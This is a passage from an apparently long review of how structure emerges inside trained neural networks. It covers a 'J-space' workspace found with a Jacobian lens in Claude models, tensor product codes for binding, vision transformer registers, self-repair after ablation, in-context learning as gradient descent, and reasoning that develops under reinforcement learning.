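For each token and layer, the lens defines one direction in the residual stream, called a *J-lens vector*. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so some combination of them can produce almost any activation. The *J-space* contains only the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. For example, if a three-dimensional space had three J-lens vectors at right angles and only one could be used at a time, the J-space would be three rays from a single point, even though the three vectors together can reach any position. The J-space is therefore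 a small family of patterns in the same residual stream that carries everything else, not a separate set of neurons or a part of the network set aside for storage.

### Does the model use what the lens finds?

To find out whether these patterns affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", a swap leaves 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. After such a swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" to the spider question. Across 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, the answer changed to match the swapped-in concept in 70 per cent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

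Swapping the middle step, here the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model evidently computes the animal first and uses it to compute the number. If the pattern for "spider" had simply contained some of the pattern for "8", swapping the animals would have worked only because it also swapped the answers, and both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

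The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each middle step, they averaged the model's activity over other prompts that implied the same concept, which gave them the model's pattern for that step without using the lens. They then split this pattern into a J-space part, which usually accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

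| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61 per cent |
| The remainder | 28 per cent |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6 per cent |

This is the best evidence in the paper. The remainder is much larger but has less effect, most of which depends on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

A common store must also serve many tasks. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer followed the swap in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The model may handle small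 numbers outside the J-space, or the lens's vectors for them may be wrong. Either way, the evidence for one store that serves every subject is much weaker than the France example suggests.

The model's weights also amplify and copy these patterns. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies a J-lens vector roughly ten times as strongly as a random direction. Some attention heads copy J-space patterns from one position to later ones. When the researchers switched off the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that do this best, a third of the words on the lens's top-25 list dropped out in the worst-affected layers. Switching off the same number of random heads removed 14 per cent. Without the copying heads, the model's next-token prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, so these heads mainly affect the contents of the J-space, with little direct effect on the output.

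### What works without it

Much of the model's processing does not depend on the J-space, even when the J-space contains the relevant information. In one test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The results were similar across eight passages.

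Line length gives an even clearer contrast. A model that continues a passage with regular line breaks has to keep track of how many characters it has written, yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but did not move the line breaks when the model was continuing the text. The same information can therefore be inside or outside the J-space, depending on the task.

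For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They spared any word that the intact model was about to say, to avoid simply deleting its answers. Under the heaviest ablation, which covered the most layers, accuracy on factual questions with an unspoken middle step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet's scores for summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku. Sonnet's scores hardly changed for judging whether a text is positive or negative, finding an answer in a passage, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and answering multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

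According to Anthropic's summary, simple factual recall survives, but this depends on the form of the question. Sonnet still did well on multiple-choice questions but scored below Haiku on TriviaQA, where it must produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" and the rest flexible, and admit that they cannot predict which group a new task will belong to. They also suggest defining an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so testing it requires a separate way to classify tasks in advance.

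### A middle band with limited room

The J-space contains meaningful words only in the middle layers. The researchers renumbered Sonnet's layers from 0 to 100 and found that the readouts begin to make sense at about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the same concepts tend to stay in the readouts from one word of the text to the next. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token.

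To estimate how much the J-space holds, the researchers rebuilt each activation from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers this typically took about 25 vectors, which never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. At any comma in a list of unrelated words, the J-space contained only about six of the words the model had read so far, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space once the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. The model was apparently representing the category through many of its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, the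 animals disappeared within a few words.

Another experiment looked for something like ignition. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and, in place of a country, gave the model a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

mixture = (1 − α) × B + α × A

The researchers mixed two countries, A and B, and increased A's share of the mixture, α, from 0 to 1. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from B to A, so a mixture with 30 per cent of A was roughly 30 per cent of the way from B to A. From about layer 38, the activation stayed close to B until α reached a threshold, then jumped to A. For the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle layers usually settled on one country, but which one varied from sentence to sentence.

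In the threshold equation for convection, two nearly identical starting values can likewise end up at opposite outcomes. But in this experiment the jump happens within a single run, while the weights stay fixed. It shows how a trained network handles ambiguous input and is not evidence about whether the network's organisation formed suddenly. The jump is also not specific to the J-space, because the rest of the activation settles on one country too, slightly later and less sharply.

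### Doubts about the workspace

Most of the evidence for a middle band comes from the lens. The lens uses a linear approximation to relate each layer to the final one, and this might fail in the early layers because they are so far from the final layer. The researchers accept that the early layers may contain concepts the lens cannot read. The experiment with mixed countries partly addresses this objection, because one of its measurements does not use the lens and also changes at about layer 38. This supports a change in processing at that depth, but does not show that a common store begins there.

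The lens can also miss concepts because it has one vector per token. For example, it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Qwen, a Chinese model, has single tokens for some whole phrases. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found that when Qwen read ambiguous sentences such as puns, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun. These preliminary results suggest that a model's internal concepts can be more abstract than a list of English words would reveal.

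In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. The third is that this stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them, as global workspace theory describes. They think the paper strongly supports the first claim and that the evidence for the second is suggestive but inconclusive.

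They object that the lens selects patterns for their large effect on the model's output, which makes it less surprising that these patterns are unusually influential. The patterns could also affect the rest of the network through many unrelated mechanisms. The attention heads that copy J-space patterns are evidence for a shared mechanism, but the reported scores are averages, so each head might copy only some of the patterns.

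Gurnee and colleagues also do not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules, as the theory requires. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, but in other models, and nobody has shown that these neurons exchange results through a common store. Another difference is that signals in the brain loop between regions, which can keep a thought active, whereas a transformer can only imitate such loops within a run, for as many steps as its layers allow.

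The largest gap in the evidence on self-organisation is the history of the structure. The J-space already exists before *post-training*, when developers teach a model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text must be enough to produce it. The researchers do not know when in earlier training it forms, whether it forms gradually or suddenly, or how it changes with the size of the model. Without this information, they have no earlier copy of the model in which to repeat the ablations, and no evidence that the structure needs a large network.

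### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop and test the modern version of global workspace theory, call the results a landmark because they provide a version of the theory with a concrete, testable mechanism. The network started without any division between modules and a workspace, and training did not explicitly reward one. Dehaene and Naccache therefore suggest that a workspace may be a general solution that brains and artificial networks both reach when they must chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results.

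In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown ignition and proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength, and Anthropic's team then added the experiment with mixed countries. They also thought 25 concepts was high, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. The lists of words partly answered this objection. They accept that the J-space has a limited capacity but still doubt that its limits resemble a person's.

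Another difference is that the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections in the brain, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. A brain also stays active without input, whereas a transformer only processes what it receives. Dehaene and Naccache treat the lack of dedicated neurons as an implementation detail. This is reasonable if the question is what the network can do, but it means the J-space resembles the brain more in function than in structure.

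They propose further tests from psychology. In one, a sequence's last word depends on its first, with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This kind of test is useful because researchers can lengthen the gap step by step without first deciding whether a task is flexible or automatic.

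### An attempt to repeat the results

The weights of Claude models are not public, so outside researchers have to look for the structure in other models. Nanda and two junior researchers used 25 passages of text to build a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, although the detailed results are mixed.

| Test | Result in Claude | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
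| Swapping an item the model is about to name | Reliably changes the answer | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Dividing the layers by the geometry of the lens | Three main bands | Four or five bands, with less clear boundaries |
| Finding and swapping concepts shared between languages | Works | Works |
| Swapping the unspoken step in a factual question | Takes effect earlier than swapping the answer | Works less well than swapping the answer |
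| Finding planned rhymes and steps in arithmetic | Works | Fails |

The result for factual questions matters most. Suppose the model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It could first find "France" and use it to look up "Paris". Or it could find a general pattern for French things, separately work out that the answer should be a capital city, and add the two together. "France" and "Paris" would then share a component, so swapping "France" would change the answer even though it wasn't a step in the reasoning. In Claude, the timing of the effects makes this second explanation unlikely, but the results in Qwen fit it.

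Nanda suspects that the test questions were too easy, and that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic reflect either mistakes in the experiment or a less capable model. These explanations are all plausible, but the strongest part of the evidence still lacks independent confirmation. Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory, partly because the original tests cover such different tasks. He takes no position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

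### Why a common code might form

Nanda had expected something like this before the paper appeared. A model that reasons in several steps has to keep its intermediate results in the residual stream, because later layers can get them only from there. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, one consistent pattern for it is more efficient than a separate pattern for each pair of circuits. A result that only one circuit uses doesn't need a shared pattern.

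It is less obvious why these patterns resemble the directions that make the model output the corresponding words. Nanda suggests that the circuits need to use the same direction, but that any direction would do. Each training update involves only a few circuits and may push them in fairly arbitrary directions. But if the updates share even a slight tendency towards the output direction for "basketball", that tendency accumulates while the other pushes mostly cancel out.

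Suppose each update adds a random push of size 1 and a constant push of 0.1 towards the output direction. After 25 updates, the random pushes add up to about 5 and the constant ones to 2.5. After 10,000 updates, the random pushes add up to about 100 and the constant ones to 1,000, because the sum of independent random pushes grows only with the square root of their number. The output vocabulary would then act like the small constant push in the equation for convection rolls, which settled an outcome otherwise left to chance.

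If Nanda is right, the common code is a good example of self-organisation. The designers supply the residual stream and the vocabulary, but the circuits converge on a shared code because of how they affect one another during training. This explanation doesn't require a system far from thermodynamic equilibrium, and it makes the result fairly predictable. Researchers could test it by tracking, over the course of training, the directions that different circuits use for the same concept. The directions should start out scattered and gradually align, first for the concepts that the most circuits share.

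### Binding words to roles

Even a perfect list of the concepts in a workspace would not show the role each one plays. The lens might show "cats", "chase" and "dogs", but not which animal is chasing the other. Adding the three patterns together does not help, since the sum is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". To understand such sentences, a model must somehow attach each word to its role, a challenge cognitive scientists call the *binding problem*.

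In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested one possible solution, the *tensor product representation*, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It treats a sentence or a list as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "subject" or "first". Every filler and role has its own vector. Multiplying each number in a filler's vector by each number in its role's vector gives a grid of numbers for the pair, and adding up the grids encodes the whole structure.

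Take the two-word list "cat, dog". Let the vector for "cat" be (1, 2) and the one for "dog" (3, 1), and let the role "first" be (1, 1) and the role "second" (1, −1). Written out row by row, the calculation is

cat as first: (1, 1, 2, 2)

dog as second: (3, −3, 1, −1)

sum: (4, −2, 3, 1)

For "dog, cat" the sum is (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two orders have different codes. Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both. The words can also be recovered from the sum. For the first word of "cat, dog", each row of the grid is multiplied entry by entry by the role vector (1, 1), and the products are added and halved. The two rows give (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "cat".

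In a real network, such a code could be stretched, rotated and shifted until no pattern was visible in the numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow for one more step:

E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Here f and r are the vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication described above. W stretches and rotates the result, b shifts it, and E is the final code.

### Replacing a network's code with an equation

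To test whether trained networks use such codes, the researchers replaced part of a network with the equation. Their simplest case was a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into the reversed list. The researchers adjusted the vectors, W and b in the equation until its output was as close as possible to the encoder's. They then removed the encoder and gave the equation's output to the original decoder without retraining it. The substitution counted as a success only if the decoder got every letter of an unseen list right.

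The researchers had to guess the roles, and their best guess combined each letter's position from the left with its position from the right. With these roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies of the network. When every letter had the same role, so that the equation kept the letters but lost their order, the substitution failed.

The method also worked well for four types of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. Average accuracy was 97.3 per cent for one combination of network and task and above 99 per cent for all the others. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse in every case, even though it had 729 roles and the best scheme had 21, so the equation does not succeed just because it has many adjustable numbers. When the researchers trained networks to put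 letters in alphabetical order, a task where the original order is irrelevant, a code that ignored order worked well.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven large language models with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. These models produce a vector for every token, so they first examined the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, whose vector might sum up the preceding words. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from this vector. The decoder reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and usually got more than 85 per cent of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences exactly right. When they replaced the full stop's vector with the equation's output, the decoder did about as well on lists and equally well on simple sentences.

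On complex sentences, it did better with the equation than with the model's own vectors, often by a wide margin. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models use this kind of code imperfectly and that the equation gives a cleaner version of it. Roles based on a word's position in the sentence also worked much better than roles based on grammar. The full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order, a simpler structure than the grammatical trees of traditional linguistics.

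A separately trained decoder shows that the information is present, but the language model might not use it. The researchers therefore ran a larger substitution in GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The tasks covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, such as turning a sentence into the passive. They left the instructions alone, replaced the model's vectors for the rest of the input in every layer with the equation's output, and found that the model behaved largely the same when it produced its answer.

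The equation also predicts how to edit a code. With roles that count from the left, subtracting the code for "Q S" from the code for "Q M Z" and adding the code for "V S" should give the code for "V M Z", because the S terms cancel and V replaces Q in the first position. The researchers used this property to change what networks represent. For example, they could move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This meets the requirement for a test that edits the contents of a structure and predicts the result.

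The networks combine words and roles systematically, rather than memorising a separate pattern for every pair, such as "scientist as subject". The researchers tested this by fitting the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The equation still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject.

### How general the code is

A successful substitution shows that the equation captures the information the decoder needs, but not that the network uses exactly the roles the researchers chose. For example, a network that records only positions from the left would also pass a test that allows positions from both ends. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they do not explain how networks compute these codes.

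Nobody specified the symbol-like codes, and they appear in networks with very different designs. Even small networks that only rearrange up to six letters have them, so they do not depend on great size. The tasks partly explain this, because a network can't reverse a list without recording where each letter is. But many different codes could do this, so the agreement between designs suggests that training favours this form.

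It is also uncertain whether the codes belong to the workspace. McCoy and colleagues approximated whole activations, and in Claude most of an activation's variance lies outside the J-space. A model could therefore encode who chased whom in one part of the residual stream and share only the concepts, without their roles, through the J-space. Researchers could test this by moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer while holding the J-space fixed, then asking the model which one is clever.

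In GPT-OSS-20b, the researchers fitted separate equations for each task and layer, so good results do not show that arithmetic, logic and grammar share one code. If these tasks do share a code, an equation fitted to several of them together should work nearly as well as the separate ones, and the role vectors learned from some tasks should also work for the others.

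## Existing parts put to uses nobody planned

The codes for words and roles form in the residual stream, which designers built to carry information between layers. Training sometimes gives a part a job its designers did not intend at all, most clearly in models that process images.

### Blank patches that store information about the whole image

A *vision transformer* cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each one as a token. An extra class token, which belongs to no patch, collects a summary of the image. Designers expected each patch's vector to describe that patch.

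Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that some patches serve another purpose. In the largest model in the DINOv2 family, 2.37 per cent of the patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others, or about six in an image of 256 patches. These outliers were mostly in plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours and adds little information. They stood out from about layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of training and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

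Probes showed that the outliers had lost information about their own patch. A probe correctly predicted a patch's position 42 per cent of the time from an ordinary vector and 23 per cent of the time from an outlier. But outliers contained much more information about the image as a whole. A probe identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17 per cent of the time from a single ordinary vector, 79 per cent from a single outlier and 87 per cent from the class token. The gap between ordinary vectors and outliers was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where the probe was right 66 per cent of the time from an ordinary vector and 69 per cent from an outlier.

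Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store and process global information. They therefore gave the models extra tokens, called *registers*, that do not come from the image and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches. On one test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35 to 55, although another model's fell slightly.

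In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the stored information. They traced the outliers in an image model called OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons. By editing the activations of such neurons, they could move the outliers to any patch they chose, or to an added token that the model had not seen in training. The added token worked about as well as trained registers. When they set the neurons to zero instead, accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20 per cent. The model evidently needs the outliers, though their location does not matter much.

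Storage is probably only part of the reason the model needs registers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that registers act as constant biases, which add much the same thing to attention whatever the image shows. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found that some registers attract attention but have very small value vectors, so a head that attends to them does almost nothing. Others broadcast content to the rest of the image.

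Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, trace the problem to the start of training. They checked whether the patch whose vector was most similar to the class token lay within the frame around the main object. It did in 43 per cent of images for a vision transformer and 68 per cent for ResNet, an older design without attention. The transformer's figure barely changed during training, and registers did not improve it. Shi and colleagues think the model spreads information about the object into the background because the training labels describe only whole images and attention connects every patch to every other. When they restricted attention to small windows, the figure rose from 50 to 60 per cent in a smaller model, but its accuracy in naming objects fell from 72 to 64 per cent.

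On this account, the outliers are a late result of something that begins early. But the measure does not detect the outliers themselves, so the information could spread early and concentrate in a few patches later.

Later evidence has weakened the case for a size threshold. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but found outliers in small models from other families. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. In one design that shrinks its patch grid in stages, outliers were less useful than ordinary patches for naming the object. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause of the outliers an open question.

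This reuse amounts to a new, unplanned circuit that carries information about the whole image. Many tasks can use the circuit, but a handful of neurons can control where it forms. Designers have since built on what the networks learned. *ViT-5* (2026) includes registers in an updated vision transformer, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks.

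### Compensation for missing parts

Work can also seem to shift between parts of a network within a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a language model with 7 billion weights and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the altered layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the answer's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

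Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes networks to develop backups, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggested that gradient descent might sometimes break parts of a network by accident and so favour backups even without dropout, but they called this conjecture.

Some of the apparent repair happens without any other part taking over the removed head's work. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

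Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found an even simpler source. Before its final step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division, called *normalisation*, amplifies whatever remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d

Here S′ is the size after the removal and d is the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, d is 0.5 and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even if no later layer responds. Across several models, normalisation made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average, although Rushing and Nanda warn against treating this figure as precise. Compensation also varied greatly between tokens and was sometimes larger than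 the damage.

Normalisation explains only part of the recovery. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) kept the scaling fixed in GPT-2 small, and the known backup heads still showed 81 per cent of their usual increase. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured each source of recovery separately. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs contributing more, 0.32 from heads that normally suppress the predicted name suppressing it less, and 0.14 from normalisation.

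Even the largest share need not come from parts that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening a signal in steps. Four language models judged whether statements were true, a task in which one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. An emergency backup would do nothing until the signal was weak enough and then start to contribute. Most of the parts that Ahmad and colleagues examined instead followed a straight line:

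contribution = a + γλ

The strength of the signal, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. A part with a = −0.2 and γ = −1 contributes −1.2 in the intact model and −0.2 when λ is 0. Its contribution rises because it was already counteracting the signal, and that effect shrinks as the signal does. An ordinary ablation would make it look as if the part had compensated for the lost signal.

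Of 81 parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that the researchers checked. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the release of opposition already present. This is convincing for their task, but they chose parts that promote or suppress words related to truth, and such parts may be unusually likely to oppose one another. However, the same rule held for seven of ten heads in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John.

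"Active repair" is hard to define, since by Ashby's argument a damaged network still follows the same rule. A more useful test is to stop particular parts from responding and measure how much worse the output gets, as Gupta and colleagues did in six models from the Pythia family. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, in logits.

| | 410 million weights | 12 billion weights |
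|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss at the output | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss when selected backup heads cannot respond | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss when suppressing heads cannot respond either | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The small model did slightly better after the damage, mostly because its suppressing heads suppressed less. The large model had much less suppression to reduce. Its backup heads still helped, but about two thirds of the damage remained. Compensation did not weaken steadily with size, and the study covers only one task and one copy of each model. Still, the results don't support the idea that larger networks are better at reorganising themselves after damage.

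Compensation is at most a temporary change of use, which ends when researchers put the missing part back.

### Learning procedures inside a single pass

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay frozen, so its activations must carry out some kind of learning procedure. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that this procedure is gradient descent.

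Suppose a prompt gives two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks what goes with 3. An ordinary program could fit the rule y = wx by gradient descent. If w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and the loss is half the average squared error, then one step gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = 1

and the prediction for 3 is 3. An attention head can get the same number without ever calculating w. Let the query be 3, the keys 1 and 2, and the values 2 and 4. The head multiplies the query by each key, uses the results to weight the values, and scales the sum by 0.1:

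0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3

A second layer can take a second step, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and further steps bring it closer to the right answer, 6. The match is exact only for *linear* attention, which, unlike standard attention, doesn't turn scores into shares that add up to one.

The calculation shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on thousands of random problems of this kind, each with ten examples. Its error matched that of one step of gradient descent, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Weights partway between the trained layer's and the hand-built ones worked equally well, which suggests that the two were essentially the same solution. Networks with more layers learned to improve on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature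 of the loss. Researchers use the term *mesa-optimiser* for an optimiser that training produces inside a network.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that none of this shows what real language models do. Von Oswald's networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. The hand-built query and key matrices would also be almost all zeros at the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices are not. But a network can store the same calculation in a rotated form with no zeros, which weakens this second objection.

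Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's answers changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged the examples. Versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time do depend on order, but their sensitivity to order differed from the model's. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

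Researchers are still investigating the idea. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends it to standard attention and to sorting examples into classes, but its subtitle says only that transformers "may" learn this way. The small networks clearly developed a new circuit. Their designers rewarded learning from examples without specifying the method. A large language model that used one such procedure for many different tasks would have a new general organisation, but the evidence does not show that real language models do this.

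### Reasoning that grows under reinforcement learning

Designers meant a model's output to deliver the answer, but the model can also use it to work the answer out. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek started from a *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it no human-written worked solutions. It rewarded correct answers and use of a required format.

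As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps or tried another approach. The engineers had not rewarded length or checking. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. Longer answers let a network of fixed depth carry out more steps.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning models improve by imitating a conversation between several points of view. In its experiments, base models rewarded only for accuracy began to write more conversationally, and models first trained on dialogues improved much faster than those first trained on monologues. This is good evidence that the conversational style helps training. It doesn't show that a separate group of neurons produces each point of view, because a single process can write all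 of them.

Base models are also trained on a great many conversations. In 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore found that the base model behind R1-Zero already produced text reconsidering its answers before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in answer length to the training rule, which divided each answer's reward or penalty by its length. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, each token receives 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. This lighter penalty per token can make answers longer without improving the reasoning.

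Researchers at Tsinghua University raised a broader doubt the same year by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts their base models caught up and often solved more problems. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and that training raises this to 80 per cent on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. Given hundreds of attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten problems, three more than the trained model could.

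| | Problems solved in 1 attempt, on average | Problems solved in 100 attempts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Training has made the model far more useful but has reduced the number of problems it can solve at all. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly makes good behaviours more frequent and can remove some rare ones.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. Answers in the competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem would have about a 63 per cent chance of including the right answer. But the Tsinghua researchers had checked some of the base models' solutions to hard problems by hand and found valid reasoning in most cases, so luck does not explain all the successes. A team at Nvidia responded to the Tsinghua result by training a model for much longer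 on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

Both sides could be right about different training runs. A short run may mostly select from what the base model already does, while a long one can build on each behaviour as it becomes reliable. There is also no sharp line between a rare ability and a missing one. If a solution needs 20 steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the model would produce it about once in a million attempts. Training that made every step reliable would appear to add a new ability, even if the model could already perform each step.

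The base model can also serve as the earlier copy needed for a causal test of reorganisation. If strengthening the activity behind checking or changing perspective made the base model reason as well as the trained model, reinforcement learning would have changed only how the model uses its existing parts.

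## What a fixed design rules out, and networks built to rewire themselves

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write longer answers, but it can't add a layer to the model. Any structure that forms during training has to fit within the design people chose beforehand.

### Wiring, frozen weights and depth

Training cannot add a connection that the design lacks. In most language models, for example, attention reaches only the current token and earlier ones. In "The bank was steep", the vector at "bank" cannot include information from "steep", which would show that the bank belongs to a river. The network can work around the missing connection only by combining the two words at "steep" or later.

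Frozen weights prevent lasting change in a network during use. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that even a user's praise has no effect on the weights. If a chatbot keeps notes in a file, the change is in the network and file together, which form a coupled machine in Ashby's sense.

Depth limits how many steps of a recurrent process a transformer can imitate in a single pass. If each step takes one layer, a transformer with L layers can imitate at most L steps.

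Take a network with L = 4 and a prompt that lists eight arrows:

1→4, 2→6, 3→7, 4→2, 5→8, 6→3, 7→5, 8→1

The task is to start at 1 and follow six arrows. The first layer finds 4, the second 2, the third 6 and the fourth 3. The pass ends there, two steps short of the answer. If the network writes "3" into the text, the next pass can start from 3. Its first layer finds 7 and its second finds 5, which is the answer. With L layers, a task with n steps takes n/L passes, rounded up.

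Writing out the 3 matters because attention cannot read the last layer's output. In the second pass, attention in layer 2 can read what layer 1 produced at earlier positions, but only the chosen token gets from layer 4 back to layer 1. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, whereas the residual stream of DeepSeek-V4-Pro holds 7,168 numbers at each position. The J-space has the same restriction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that its contents spread within one pass and not through recurrent loops.

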